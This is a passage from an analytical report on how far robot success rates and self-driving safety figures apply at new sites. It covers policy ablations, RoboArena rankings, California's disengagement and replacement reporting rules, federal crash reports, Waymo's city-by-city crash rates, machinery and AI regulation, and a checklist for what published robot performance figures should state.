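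This is the best evidence so far that varied training can nearly remove the penalty for a new site. But the company tested its own policy, and "about as well" is imprecise when trials are few. The paper reports ten trials per task for another experiment in the same mock rooms. If this experiment also used ten, the four tasks would give only 40 trials per policy, which could easily miss a real gap of ten percentage points. The rooms were all domestic, so the result doesn't cover a move from a house to a factory.

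Locations alone weren't enough, either. A policy trained only on data from the test rooms, without the broader pretraining, did significantly worse than the full version, even though it had seen the rooms before. The company's announcement, Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025), gives numbers for a related experiment in which the researchers left out one kind of training data at a time. The robot had to pick out the objects a person named and put them away:

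| Training data | Success with familiar types of object | Success with new types of object |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 83% | 94% |
| Without images and text from the web | 82% | 74% |
| Without laboratory data from other robots | 67% | 49% |
| Without data from fixed robot arms in other homes | 57% | 31% |

The last row is the most relevant to a change of site. Removing the recordings that fixed arms had made in many other homes cut the policy's success with new types of object by two thirds, even though it still had about 400 hours of data from wheeled robots in roughly 100 homes. The arms were a different kind of robot from the one tested, so their recordings probably helped by covering more homes and objects rather than by showing how to control the test robot.

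Unexpectedly, the full policy did better with new types of object than with familiar ones. The new objects may have been easier to pick up, or chance may have played a part. Small differences in the table don't mean much, but a fall from 94% to 31% is large enough to matter.

### Seven universities, one ranking

*RoboArena* set up a network of seven universities using the same type of robot arm, mounted on a movable table. An evaluator at one of them requests two policies from a central server and receives them without names. The evaluator chooses any scene and task, then runs both policies one after the other from closely matched starting states. Each policy gets a progress score from 0 to 100, and the evaluator records which one did better and why.

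The network made 612 such comparisons among seven policies. To check the method, evaluators also ran the other five policies on each task, which brought the total to 4,284 trials. The main result is one overall ranking of the policies, without separate success rates for each university, so it can't show how much a policy's performance changed between, say, Seoul and Montreal.

The ranking does allow for differences between tasks. The researchers assume that tasks fall into hidden types, and their model for the chance that an evaluator prefers policy A to policy B is:

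P(A preferred) = Σₜ νₜ × σ(θ_A + ψ_At − δₜ) × (1 − σ(θ_B + ψ_Bt − δₜ))

Here νₜ is the share of tasks of type t, and δₜ is their difficulty. A policy's general ability is θ, and ψ is how much better or worse it does on that type of task than expected from its general ability. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns the result into a probability. Each term is the chance that A does well on a type of task and B does not. If the types were universities, ψ would measure how much better or worse each policy did at each site than expected.

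Even that calculation would need care, because the evaluators chose their own tasks. Policies might have scored badly at one university because the lighting was poor or because its evaluators chose harder tasks. The researchers acknowledge that their design makes it hard to vary one condition at a time.

RoboArena's rankings matched the ranking from all 4,284 trials more closely than those from a conventional test, which used 17 fixed tasks in a narrower set of environments. This suggests that results from a few scenes may not reliably show which policy is better, let alone how often it succeeds. But the comparison favours RoboArena, because the reference ranking came from the same scenes as RoboArena's rankings and included the same trials.

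*What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports that some teams later volunteered to assess policies but often didn't finish the evaluations they were assigned. If teams are more likely to abandon a comparison when a policy they favour is losing, the ranking will be biased towards that policy.

### Commercial figures

Companies with paying customers could provide much more data than any laboratory, but their best-known figures can't be used to compare sites. DeepMind's 96% combines results from two car plants, and Xiaomi's 98% comes from one.

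DYNA Robotics has one of the longest commercial records for handling soft objects. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) reports that the company's robot folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and that 99% passed a quality check. The 99% covers all ten clients together. If each client had the same number of towels, the average would be 99% even if nine clients had a pass rate of 99.5% and the tenth had 94.5%. Towels would then fail 11 times as often at the tenth client as at any of the others.

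The work took place at a business called Monster Laundry, so the robot may have handled all ten clients' towels in one building. If so, the figure covers differences between towels but not between buildings.

Physical Intelligence has published results from two customers' sites for a later model, π0.6. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) reports that a laundry robot ran autonomously 92% of the time at Sea Breeze Cleaners, and that a robot in a warehouse packed 165 items an hour. The first figure is a share of operating time and the second is a speed, so they can't show how performance varied between the two sites. Publishing both measures for both sites would have allowed a limited comparison, but most of the difference would probably come from the tasks, because folding clothes and packing boxes are such different jobs.

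These figures don't share a common task or measure, so they can't be used to calculate how much results vary between commercial sites. Self-driving cars are better documented, and their crash rates can be compared city by city.

### Which tasks have evidence of transfer

Rivière and Denain reviewed 14 robot tasks for the research organisation Epoch AI in February 2026 and looked for evidence that robots could do each one in new places or with new objects. They found little, and advise that "unless transfer is explicitly shown, it should not be assumed". The table gives some of their findings:

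| Task | Evidence of transfer |
|---|---|
| Folding laundry | New homes, other new locations and new garments |
| Tidying a bedroom | New homes and new objects |
| Cleaning a kitchen | Parts of the job in new homes, but no tests with different amounts of food residue or a nearly full dishwasher |
| Watering plants | None for new plants or locations |
| Taking out rubbish | None in real homes |
| Sorting packages | None for other types or sizes of package |
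| Inserting small objects, such as keys | None for new objects or locations |
| Carrying people inside buildings | Largely untested, because most robots work in buildings that someone has mapped |

Helix 2.5 came out seven months after the review and added far more trials, but hardly any new types of task. Folding towels, making beds and picking up toys all belong to the two types of household task that already had the best evidence.

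The review also helps explain why factories and warehouses have so little evidence of this kind. Their owners can often design the surroundings around the robot and keep them stable, so a robot can be worth buying even if it would fail elsewhere. Rivière and Denain estimate from interviews with roboticists that some warehouse robots exceed 99% reliability under such conditions. There are still few measurements of how much worse the same robots would do in a warehouse with a different layout or range of goods.

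## What the law makes operators report

Self-driving cars have the longest public record of interventions of any robot because California required their developers to report them. For about a decade, every company testing automated cars on the state's roads had to send a yearly report of its disengagements to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the testing permits. The DMV published the reports, and journalists used them to rank the companies. The DMV ended the reporting requirement in April 2026.

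### California's disengagement reports

*Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, a former rule in the California Code of Regulations, defined a disengagement as a deactivation of the autonomous mode either because the technology had detected a failure or because safe operation required the test driver to take over immediately. For cars without a driver, it meant a deactivation needed for the safety of the car, its occupants or the public. Disengagements therefore included safety interventions, such as a driver grabbing the wheel to avoid a cyclist, but also cases where a car handed back control at a red light because a sensor had failed, even if nobody was in danger.

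Companies had to report the miles they drove in autonomous mode, the number of disengagements and the reason for each. Twenty companies had to file for 2017, according to Automotive Testing Technology International.

The duty applied only to cars with a testing permit, so the reports left out miles driven under a deployment permit, which companies need to charge passengers. The California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) gives a rough idea of how many miles that was. All companies together drove just over 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, drove 32.3 million miles with passengers between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025.

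### Why nobody could compare the rates

Apple's filing for 2018 shows how much the reported rate depended on the definition of a disengagement. Until the end of June that year, Apple logged every return to manual driving and counted 76,557 in 24,604 miles, or about three per mile. From July it counted only "important" disengagements, which might have led to a safety problem or a traffic violation, and reported 28 in 56,135 miles, or one every 2,005 miles. The reported rate fell more than 6,000-fold between the two periods.

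Small counts also made the reported rates unreliable. The Chinese company Baidu reported one disengagement every 206 miles for 2018 and one every 18,050 miles for 2019, when Waymo reported one every 13,219. But Baidu had only six disengagements in 2019. If they were independent, the 95% confidence interval for its 2019 figure runs from about 8,300 to 49,000 miles, so its lead over Waymo could easily have been luck.

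The route affects a car's disengagement rate as much as the definition of a disengagement does. Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, reported in 2017 that its cars met emergency vehicles more than 40 times as often per mile in San Francisco as in the suburbs of Phoenix. With the same software, a car that needed help only with emergency vehicles would therefore have disengaged more than 40 times as often per mile in San Francisco. The rate also depends on the purpose of the test, because a developer that sends its cars to difficult junctions to find faults will report more disengagements than one that repeats a familiar route, even if its cars are better.

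The California DMV has described the old reporting duty in two ways. Its *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains the 2026 rules, states that companies had to report any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones. The legal definition was narrower, covering only deactivations that involved a detected failure or a safety need. Given this inconsistency, companies probably interpreted the duty in both ways too.

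The industry opposed any expansion of the reports. Companies argued that the counts included routine events unrelated to safety and that other measures were more closely related to safety. The California DMV agreed and concluded that the reports gave no meaningful insight into safety. Public rankings also create a bad incentive for companies to tell their drivers to wait before taking over, because each takeover makes the company look worse.

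The campaign group Consumer Watchdog wanted to keep the reports. It argued that they and the crash reports "give the public a window into the state of self-driving technology", as Automotive Testing Technology International quotes it. The group used the 2017 filings to argue that the cars still needed a human driver. Its position is reasonable because when a test driver prevents a crash, there is no crash report, and a record of the takeover may be the only public evidence of the danger.

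The companies were right that the rates couldn't be used to rank them. But this is a better reason to tighten the definition and break down miles by road type than to stop publishing the rates. The trend in a single company's rate can also be informative if its definition and routes stay the same.

### What replaced them

The new rules replace the single disengagement report with several narrower ones. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* contains the details:

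| Report | What it records |
|---|---|
| System failures | Each time a test driver took over because a malfunction kept the system from driving reliably, with the time, place and cause |
| Immobilizations | Each time a driverless car stopped in a traffic lane and someone had to retrieve it or drive it away, with the minutes it stood there |
| Hard braking | Each time the system slowed the car by at least 3 metres per second (about 11 km/h), braking harder than 5 m/s² for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or more |
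| Miles travelled | Each test car's miles in autonomous mode, separately for testing with and without a driver |
| Collisions | The same report that the company files with the federal government |

Companies with a deployment permit must now file these reports too, except the one on hard braking, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee. The new operational reports became compulsory 120 days after the rules took effect, which was in late August 2026 if the rules took effect on the day they were approved, 28 April. Robotaxi companies also have separate duties to the state's Public Utilities Commission. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes those duties as unchanged.

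The system-failure report comes closest to the old disengagement report, but it may leave out some of the most important events. For example, a test driver might brake because the car has misjudged a cyclist's speed. The old definition covered this because safety required the driver to take over. Under the new one, a company could argue that the software made a poor decision but did not malfunction. The DMV could reject that argument, since the rule also counts degraded performance as a failure.

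The new rule is stricter about simulations. Companies must report these failures whatever a simulation predicts would have happened next, so they can't leave out a takeover just because it suggests the car would have driven safely without one.

Immobilizations matter even when nobody is hurt, because a stopped car can block a fire engine. The DMV used to learn of them from social media and the news. The definition of an immobilization seems to exclude a car that blocks a lane for ten minutes and then drives off after advice from a remote assistant, although the form lists a remote assistant's command among the ways someone may have moved the car.

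Hard braking has the clearest definition, because software can find every event in the car's data without anyone judging whether it was dangerous. The resulting rates can still mislead, because companies report braking events only from roads with speed limits of at least 35 mph but report miles from all roads. Suppose two companies' cars each brake hard once per 1,000 miles on the faster roads, but one company does 80% of its driving there and the other 20%. Dividing events by total miles gives one per 1,250 miles for the first company and one per 5,000 for the second, although their rates on the faster roads are the same.

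California's rules also address how far evidence from one place applies to another. A company must seek a change to its driverless testing permit before testing its cars in a new area. For an ordinary car, it must have driven at least 25,000 miles with a test driver across the conditions in which the car is meant to operate. Makers of heavy trucks need 500,000 such miles before any driverless testing, and up to 400,000 of them may come from other states if the conditions there are the same or comparable. The California DMV judges whether conditions are comparable by road type, speeds, lane use, climate and signs, among other things.

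This is a sensible principle, but only frequent problems are likely to show up in 25,000 miles. Even if no crash occurs in that distance, the 95% upper bound on the crash rate is about one per 8,300 miles.

### The federal crash reports

The US government collects data on outcomes instead of interventions. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes. The current order, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), was issued in April 2025, took effect that June, and runs until April 2028.

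A company must report a crash on a public road if the automated driving system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the impact until the crash was over. The report is due within five days if the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, set off an airbag, or left a vehicle needing a tow. Because of the 30-second rule, a company must still report a crash if its system handed over control just before the impact.

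Companies report less serious crashes monthly. These include crashes with property damage likely to exceed $1,000, and those with smaller damage if the automated car was the only vehicle involved or struck something. Companies have lighter reporting duties for driver-assistance systems, which still need an attentive human driver. A company that fails to report risks a fine of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

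A crash is easier to define than a disengagement, but the federal data don't give a crash rate, because companies need not report how many vehicles they run or how far they drive. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that its counts are not adjusted for either. By June 2026 companies had reported 1,352 crashes in California and 435 in Arizona since the scheme began, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee. California's streets might be harder for the cars, or companies might drive more there, and the federal counts don't show which.

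Changes to the order also affect the trend. The earlier version covered every crash of a car with an automated driving system, but the 2025 version leaves out some minor ones, so the count could fall even if the cars don't improve. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* estimates that the changes cut the companies' annual paperwork from 31,319 hours to 19,208. The changes also ended the monthly filing that confirmed a company had nothing to report, so a missing report could now mean no crash or a failure to file. California's new rules, by contrast, require companies to report a zero.

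NHTSA asked in 2026 for approval to collect the reports for another three years. In *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, the consumer organisation Consumer Reports called mandatory incident reporting essential to the agency's work.

### Waymo's crash rates by city

Waymo voluntarily publishes the missing denominator, the number of miles its cars drive without a human driver. The total had reached 271.3 million by the end of June 2026, and Waymo also publishes the miles for each of five metropolitan areas. It compares its crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

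Waymo calculates that it had 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than the human benchmark, a reduction of 82%. This implies about 1,026 crashes for human drivers and 185 for Waymo, or roughly 3.8 and 0.7 per million miles. For crashes that caused a serious injury or a death, Waymo calculates a reduction of 95%. The counts include crashes that were someone else's fault.

An outside comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* covers about 50 million driverless miles and counts crashes serious enough for a police report. Waymo's overall rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same places, but the difference varied widely between cities:

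| Area | Waymo's crash rate against human drivers (IIHS) | Waymo's driverless miles to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% lower | 92.1 million |
| Los Angeles | 71% lower | 67.1 million |
| San Francisco | 35% lower | 82.4 million (Bay Area) |
| Austin | 4% higher | 21.1 million |
| Atlanta | No figure | 8.6 million |

The miles are Waymo's latest totals, and IIHS studied only an earlier part of them. Its estimate of a 68% reduction is based on 64 driverless crashes. If those crashes were independent, random variation alone means the true reduction could be anywhere from about 59% to 75%. The figures for single cities are much less certain, and IIHS notes that its Austin sample was relatively small.

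A local comparison helps with transfer because it can cancel out the difficulty of the place. Suppose that city i has a difficulty dᵢ, which multiplies everyone's crash rate:

Waymo's rate in city i = dᵢ × w
human drivers' rate in city i = dᵢ × h

Dividing one by the other gives w/h, which does not depend on the city. If steep hills and double-parked vans make crashes twice as common for everyone, Waymo's crash rate doubles but its ratio to the human rate stays the same. Waymo could then estimate its crash rate in a new city by multiplying the local human rate by this ratio. A factory could do something similar by measuring how often its workers drop or misplace the same parts, as Xiaomi did when it compared its robot's 98% with its workers' 99%.

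The cancellation works only if a place is equally hard for people and machines. The IIHS ratios run from 0.24 in Phoenix to 1.04 in Austin, so either this condition fails, the measurements are poor, or chance accounts for much of the spread. The prediction-interval formula from Higgins and colleagues, applied to the logarithms of the four ratios, gives a range for a fifth city from 98% fewer crashes than human drivers to nearly 13 times as many. That range is too pessimistic because it treats the noise in Austin's figure as a real difference between cities, but four cities are still too few for a useful prediction.

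### Disputes about the human baseline

Streetsblog SF's *Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) suggests that San Francisco's weaker result may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as police-reportable. If police record few of the minor crashes between human drivers, people look safer than they are, and Waymo's cars look worse by comparison.

Suppose that Waymo's true reduction is 76% in both Phoenix and San Francisco, and that researchers count all of its reportable crashes. For the reduction in San Francisco to appear to be 35%, the city's police would have to record only about 37 human crashes for every 100 that Phoenix's police would record under the same conditions. That gap is large, so reporting seems more likely to explain part of the difference between the cities than all of it.

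Researchers can correct for unreported crashes, but their corrections are estimates too. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study by Kusano and colleagues that covered 7.1 million Waymo miles and adjusted for underreporting, vehicle type and road type. The study found 55% fewer police-reported crashes than for human drivers and 80% fewer crashes with any reported injury. The size of the advantage depends on which crashes one counts.

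Insurance claims provide a measure that does not depend on the police. The same paper summarises a study by Di Lillo and colleagues in which Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than the driving population as a whole. Compared with people driving the latest generation of cars, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so older cars with worse brakes explain little of the difference. Claims are still an imperfect measure, because people may be more willing to claim against a large company than against a neighbour.

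People also disagree about which human driver should be the standard. The average includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so a robotaxi could be safer than average and still be more dangerous than a careful, sober driver. The average is the right comparison for a city deciding whether robotaxis will reduce injuries, if they replace average drivers. A passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a ride with a sober friend needs a comparison with sober drivers.

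Much of the evidence also depends on a single company's figures. Waymo chooses what it publishes, and the release notes from Waymo (2025) record changes in its data and methods, so comparing two releases requires checking that they use the same method. IIHS could calculate rates only for Waymo, because no other company's mileage was available. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the need for mileage by comparing the mix of crash types instead of their rates. This approach covers every company in the federal data, but it can't establish whether a company's cars crash more or less often than human drivers.

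These disputes are about the size of the advantage, and the studies largely agree that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers overall. Humanoids can't yet be compared with people in this way, because no company has published injury figures and working hours for humanoids alongside those for people doing the same job.

### Rules for machines in the European Union

Several sets of rules cover factory, warehouse and home robots. They commonly require a maker or employer to assess risks before anyone uses the robot, or to report an accident afterwards. They less often require publishing how well the robot performs.

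The European Union's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) is due to replace a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. It requires the manufacturer to assess the machine's risks, design against them, and warn users of those that remain. If a machine on the market turns out to be dangerous, the manufacturer must inform the national authorities. An outside body must examine safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning, such as a learned system that stops the robot when it detects a person.

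The regulation also requires records that would help to calculate an intervention rate. A machine of this kind must be able to log data on the decisions of its safety software, and the data must be kept for a year. But the log exists so that an authority can check on request whether the machine conforms to the rules, and the public has no right to see it. The regulation also requires a log of "interventions", but these are changes to the machine's software, not occasions when a person stops the robot.

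The EU AI Act of 2024 comes closer to requiring a performance rate. Providers of high-risk AI systems must state each system's accuracy, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use. They must also manage risks, monitor the system after sale and report serious incidents, normally within 15 days, or within ten if the system may have caused a death.

However, this duty may not cover a figure like DeepMind's 96%. AI in a machine is high-risk only if the law requires an outside body to assess the product and the AI is either a safety component or the regulated product itself. A bracket-picking policy on a robot with a conventional scanner and force limiter may be neither. Where the duty applies, the declared accuracy might describe how reliably a system detects people rather than how often the robot finishes its task. The provider gives the figure to the customer and doesn't have to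 publish it.

The timetable is also unsettled. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties for AI built into products until as late as August 2028. During later negotiations, lawmakers considered leaving AI in machinery to the machinery rules. A manufacturer therefore has to check which law applies when its robot is sold.

### Safety standards for robots

ISO 10218:2025 is a standard, not a law, although a regulator or a customer's contract can make it binding in practice. Part 1 covers the industrial robot itself, and Part 2 covers the complete installation. The standard requires whoever installs a robot to assess the risks of that application, including its tools, parts, layout and people. It thus treats safety as something to establish again at each site, which is sound because sites differ so much.

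Engineers who apply the standard use a failure rate for the robot's safety controls. At performance level d, which is commonly used for robot safety functions, the probability of a dangerous failure of the control circuit must be between one in ten million and one in a million per hour. This probability is calculated for parts such as relays, sensors and safety controllers. A robot can meet the requirement and still drop half the brackets it handles or trigger a hundred protective stops a day.

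This framework suits humanoids poorly because cutting the power, which makes an ordinary arm safe, may cause a two-legged robot to fall on the person the stop was meant to protect. ISO has therefore been working on a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that have to balance actively. ISO 10218 does not cover home robots, while ISO 13482 covers robots for personal care and service.

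### Accident reports in workplaces and homes

The United States regulates humanoids mainly through general workplace and product-safety law. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has no standard specific to robots, but employers must protect workers from recognised serious hazards. Employers must also report a work-related death within eight hours, and a work-related amputation, loss of an eye or hospital admission within 24 hours.

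Many employers must also post a yearly summary of injuries that includes the total hours worked, which is enough to calculate an injury rate for the whole workplace. If a warehouse's staff work a million hours in a year and have 20 recordable injuries, OSHA's formula gives 20 × 200,000 / 1,000,000 = 4 injuries per 100 full-time workers. The summary doesn't show how many of those injuries robots caused or how many hours the robots worked. It also leaves out emergency stops that prevented an injury, because it counts only injuries that occurred.

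European employers have similar duties under the EU's framework directive on workplace safety. They must assess risks, keep a list of accidents that leave someone unable to work for more than three days, and report accidents to national authorities as national law requires.

For home robots, the duty to report falls on the companies that make and sell them. American companies must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours of learning about a defect that could create a substantial hazard. In the EU, manufacturers must report accidents in which a consumer product caused death or serious harm to someone's health. Neither rule requires a company to report that a robot failed at a task such as folding towels, or that a remote operator took over to finish it.

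China likewise separates accident reports from claims about performance. Its Work Safety Law requires businesses to identify and control risks, and the head of a business must report a workplace accident to the local authorities within an hour of learning of it. In early 2026, a standards committee under the industry ministry published a framework for humanoids that sets out the standards the committee wants written, including standards on safety and ethics. The framework doesn't require anyone to report a success rate.

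### No duty to publish a rate

None of these machinery, AI, workplace or product-safety rules requires a company to publish a robot's task success rate or its safety-intervention rate:

| Rules | Assess risks | Report harm or danger | Publish a performance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation | Yes | Yes, if a machine proves dangerous | No |
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | Yes | Yes, serious incidents | No, but the provider declares accuracy to users |
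| ISO 10218:2025 | Yes | No | No |
| US workplace rules | In part, through general duties | Yes, severe injuries and deaths | No, only injury totals for the workplace |
| US consumer-product rules | No general duty before sale | Yes, substantial hazards | No |
| Chinese workplace rules | Yes | Yes | No |

There are two reasonable arguments against such a duty. First, compulsory reporting could repeat the problems of the disengagement reports, with each company choosing its own definition and supervisors under pressure not to press the stop button. Second, a robot that sorts screws in a closed cell threatens the public far less than a car on a public road, and its buyer can demand figures in the contract. The second argument is weaker for a householder, who has no engineers or bargaining power, and for a worker who didn't choose the robot.

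Advertising law restricts the success rates that companies choose to publish. In both the United States and the EU, a company may not mislead its customers, so inventing a 96% success rate would be illegal. But a company may well be allowed to publish a true 96% without stating the number of trials, how it defined success or who helped the robot.

EU machinery law requires much more detail about a machine's noise than about its task success rate. The instructions must state how loud the machine is at the operator's position, or that it stays at or below 70 decibels. If the manufacturer gives a noise value, it must also give the uncertainty, the operating conditions and the measurement method. Sales literature that describes the machine's performance must repeat the noise information. A robot maker can print "96% task success" in the same brochure without giving the uncertainty, operating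 conditions or measurement method for that figure.

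## What a published figure must state

No law specifies what developers must report with a robot's success rate, so readers learn only what the developer chooses to publish. Google DeepMind publishes standard documents about its robot models, and a factory test in Erlangen, Germany, came with more operating figures than the Mercedes-Benz trial. Both are more useful than a percentage alone, but a manager at another site could not plan a shift from either.

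### Model cards and the safety report

A model card is a short document in which a developer describes an AI model's purpose, test results and limits. The card for Gemini Robotics On-Device 2, a policy that runs on the robot's own computer, is most useful for its description of the model's limits. Google DeepMind writes that the model has limited ability to handle tasks unlike its training tasks or to control robots with many joints. The company tested it mainly on two-armed robots that stand in one place, so the card's success rates don't apply to walking humanoids. For safety, the company tracked collision rates on particular robots, which is close to what someone working beside a robot needs to know, but the card doesn't give the results.

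Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the model card for the reasoning model, contains no test results and refers readers to charts in the announcement instead. For limitations, it refers them to another model's card. In the announcement, Google reports that the model sorted video frames into five stages of progress with 57.4% accuracy. A robot that relies on these classifications to decide when to start the next step will sometimes start too early or too late.

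The same card restricts how the model may be used, and a plant manager should give those restrictions more weight than any percentage. Users must apply discretion before deploying the model in production, commercial or public settings, and must not use it for safety-critical work, including in areas where a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone. This prohibition may well cover a robot that shares an aisle with people.

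Parada refers readers to Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 Safety Technical Report for details of a new test suite, ASIMOV-Agentic. The suite tests whether a reasoning model refuses unsafe commands to the policy that moves the robot, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks for a person when it is unsure, which ASIMOV-2.0 did not test. According to gmagazine, anyone can download the suite under an open licence, so outsiders can repeat the tests, which they can't do with a factory trial. But as with ASIMOV-2.0, nobody can convert the scores into interventions per hour of work.

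Readers can sometimes infer a missing trial count from the success rates. gmagazine lists rates for Gemini Robotics 2 on five tasks with a five-fingered hand: 92%, 44%, 40%, 36% and 32%. All are multiples of 4%, as they would be after 25 trials per task. With 50 trials per task, all five success counts would have to be even, which would happen by chance about one time in 32. If there were 25 trials, the 32% for the dustpan task means 8 successes, with a 95% confidence interval from 17% to 52%. Readers would not have to infer the trial count if DeepMind had published each result in a form such as "8 of 25".

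It did disclose that a single version of the model controlled all the robots in that list. The same policy therefore produced both the 89.6% that Humanoid Guide gives for precise insertion with a two-fingered gripper and the 36% for screwing in a light bulb with the hand. Without that detail, a reader might attribute the gap to different software.

### The Erlangen test

The British robot maker Humanoid tested its HMND 01 Alpha, which has two arms on a wheeled base, at a Siemens electronics factory in Erlangen. The robot took plastic crates called totes from a stack, carried them to a conveyor and put them down where workers could collect them. Humanoid (2026) reports that its engineers first built a physical copy of the set-up for development, then spent two weeks in the factory. It published the results as thresholds that the robot had met:

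| Measure | Published result |
|---|---|
| Speed | 60 tote moves per hour |
| Continuous autonomous running | More than 30 minutes |
| Uptime | More than 8 hours |
| Overall success rate | Above 90% |
| Autonomous success rate | Above 90% |

A threshold such as "above 90%" shows whether the robot was good enough for a stated purpose and doesn't suggest more precision than the data support, but it covers a wide range of success rates. At 60 moves an hour, a robot that succeeds 90.1% of the time fails about six times an hour, and one that succeeds 99.9% of the time fails about once in 17 hours.

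Giving separate overall and autonomous rates is also good practice. The overall rate presumably includes moves in which a person helped, though Humanoid defines neither term. Humanoid gives the same threshold for both rates, so help from people could account for between none and nearly a tenth of the moves.

At 60 moves an hour, the 30-minute run would contain 30 moves. If each move succeeded 90% of the time and every failure ended the run, the robot would complete 30 in a row only about 4% of the time. So it probably did better than 90%, recovered from failures by itself, or made many runs of which this was one of the longest. Reporting the number of runs would help readers distinguish between these explanations.

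Later accounts left out different parts of the results. Siemens' April press release (2026) gave the autonomous success rate and the eight hours of uptime, but not the overall rate or the 30-minute run. Siemens' newsletter *The Rise of Embodied AI* (2026), published the day before, included the 30-minute run and the overall rate, but not the autonomous rate.

Uptime usually means the time a machine is switched on and available, including time spent waiting. The Next Web (2026) nevertheless reported that the robot had handled totes autonomously for over eight hours. heise online's *Hannover Messe* described about 60 moves an hour over an operating time of eight hours, and Siemens' *Humanoids loading crates robot dogs sniffing out gas leaks* restated the uptime as "daily operating time". Eight hours at that rate would be 480 moves, 16 times as many as in the 30-minute run. The robot may have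 worked that long with pauses or help. One line giving the total number of moves attempted and hours worked would have shown whether it did.

### What a usable figure needs

Researchers have begun to propose standard forms for this information. In *Deployment intelligence for physical AI*, Ando calls for a "deployment-evidence card" in every paper about an AI-controlled robot. The card would list the robot, the site, the length of the test, the number of trials, and the number and type of human interventions. It would also cover the setup effort, the safety monitor, what the robot does when something goes wrong, and the conditions the test left out.

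Ando, who works at Panasonic's research centre in Singapore, also asks authors to write "not measured" wherever they have no data. This is useful because readers tend to fill a blank with whatever they hope is true.

Most of the operational items in the following list come from Ando. The list also includes items, such as exclusions and results by site, that a reader needs to judge how far a rate applies elsewhere.

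1. The definitions of success and intervention, including the time limit, retries, help and damage. Without them, the same log can yield rates of 79%, 91% or 98%.
2. The counts and the exposure, meaning successes, attempts, hours worked and interventions of each kind. These prevent readers from mistaking 24 successes in 25 attempts for solid evidence, or time switched on for time at work.
3. Every run in the test period, the reasons for any exclusions, and the rule for ending the test. A company could otherwise publish its best shift.
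4. The starting conditions and the success rate under each, such as loose and tangled brackets. A robot can look good because the parts were easy.
5. The preparation of the site and the data collected there for tuning. A buyer who doesn't know about the lamps and fixtures may expect the same rate without them.
6. The software and hardware versions, including the gripper and the computer that runs the policy. People otherwise attach an old policy's rate to its successor. Ando also wants the delay that 99% of the robot's responses stay within, which would help to expose a dependence on a fast network.
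7. The number of supervisors, how many robots each one watched, and their rules for stepping in. Thinner supervision can otherwise pass for a safer robot.
8. The results for each site. A pooled rate can hide one bad plant among several good ones, and it gives no idea how much the next plant might differ.
9. Any harm and near misses, preferably logged by a sensor other than the one that stops the robot. Readers otherwise confuse few stops with few dangers.
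10. Who scored the attempts, and how. A scorer who overlooks failures inflates the rate.
11. Who checked the figures. In a review of the humanoid industry, Shimel (2026), in *Bodies, Brains and the Real World*, labels figures as independent, customer-reported or vendor-reported, and warns readers not to treat companies' success rates as audited. Companies could add such a label at no cost.

### Five published figures against the list

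The table applies the list to the Mercedes-Benz, Xiaomi, BMW and Erlangen figures and to Figure's test in 30 homes. "No" means the published accounts don't give the item, though the company may well have it.

| Item | Mercedes-Benz | Xiaomi | BMW | Erlangen | 30 homes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions | No | In part | Yes | In part | Yes |
| Counts and exposure | No | In part | In part | In part | In part |
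| All runs and exclusions | No | No | No | No | No |
| Starting conditions | In part | No | No | In part | Yes |
| Preparation and tuning data | In part | No | No | In part | Yes |
| Versions | In part | No | In part | In part | Yes |
| Supervisors and stop rules | No | No | No | No | No |
| Results by site | No | One site | One site | One site | No |
| Harm and near misses | No | No | No | No | No |
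| Who scored | No | No | No | No | In part |
| Who checked | No | No | Customer, in part | Customer, in part | No |

The home test meets these requirements best, partly because a planned experiment is easier to describe than work on a busy line. The blank rows matter more than the ranking. None of the five companies or partnerships published its exclusions, the number of supervisors or a count of near misses, so a co-worker cannot judge from these figures how safe the robot is.

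The BMW column has a clear definition but no count, because Figure AI did not publish one. The project's length is also uncertain, since Shimel reports 1,250 hours over about 10 months and Figure AI says 11 months. eWeek's *BMW’s Humanoid Robot Push Tests the IT Backbone Behind Factory AI* (2026) reports that BMW is expanding its humanoid tests at Spartanburg and Leipzig. BMW could therefore soon fill in the row for results by site.

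### A disclosure that meets the list

A complete disclosure doesn't have to be long. This one is invented:

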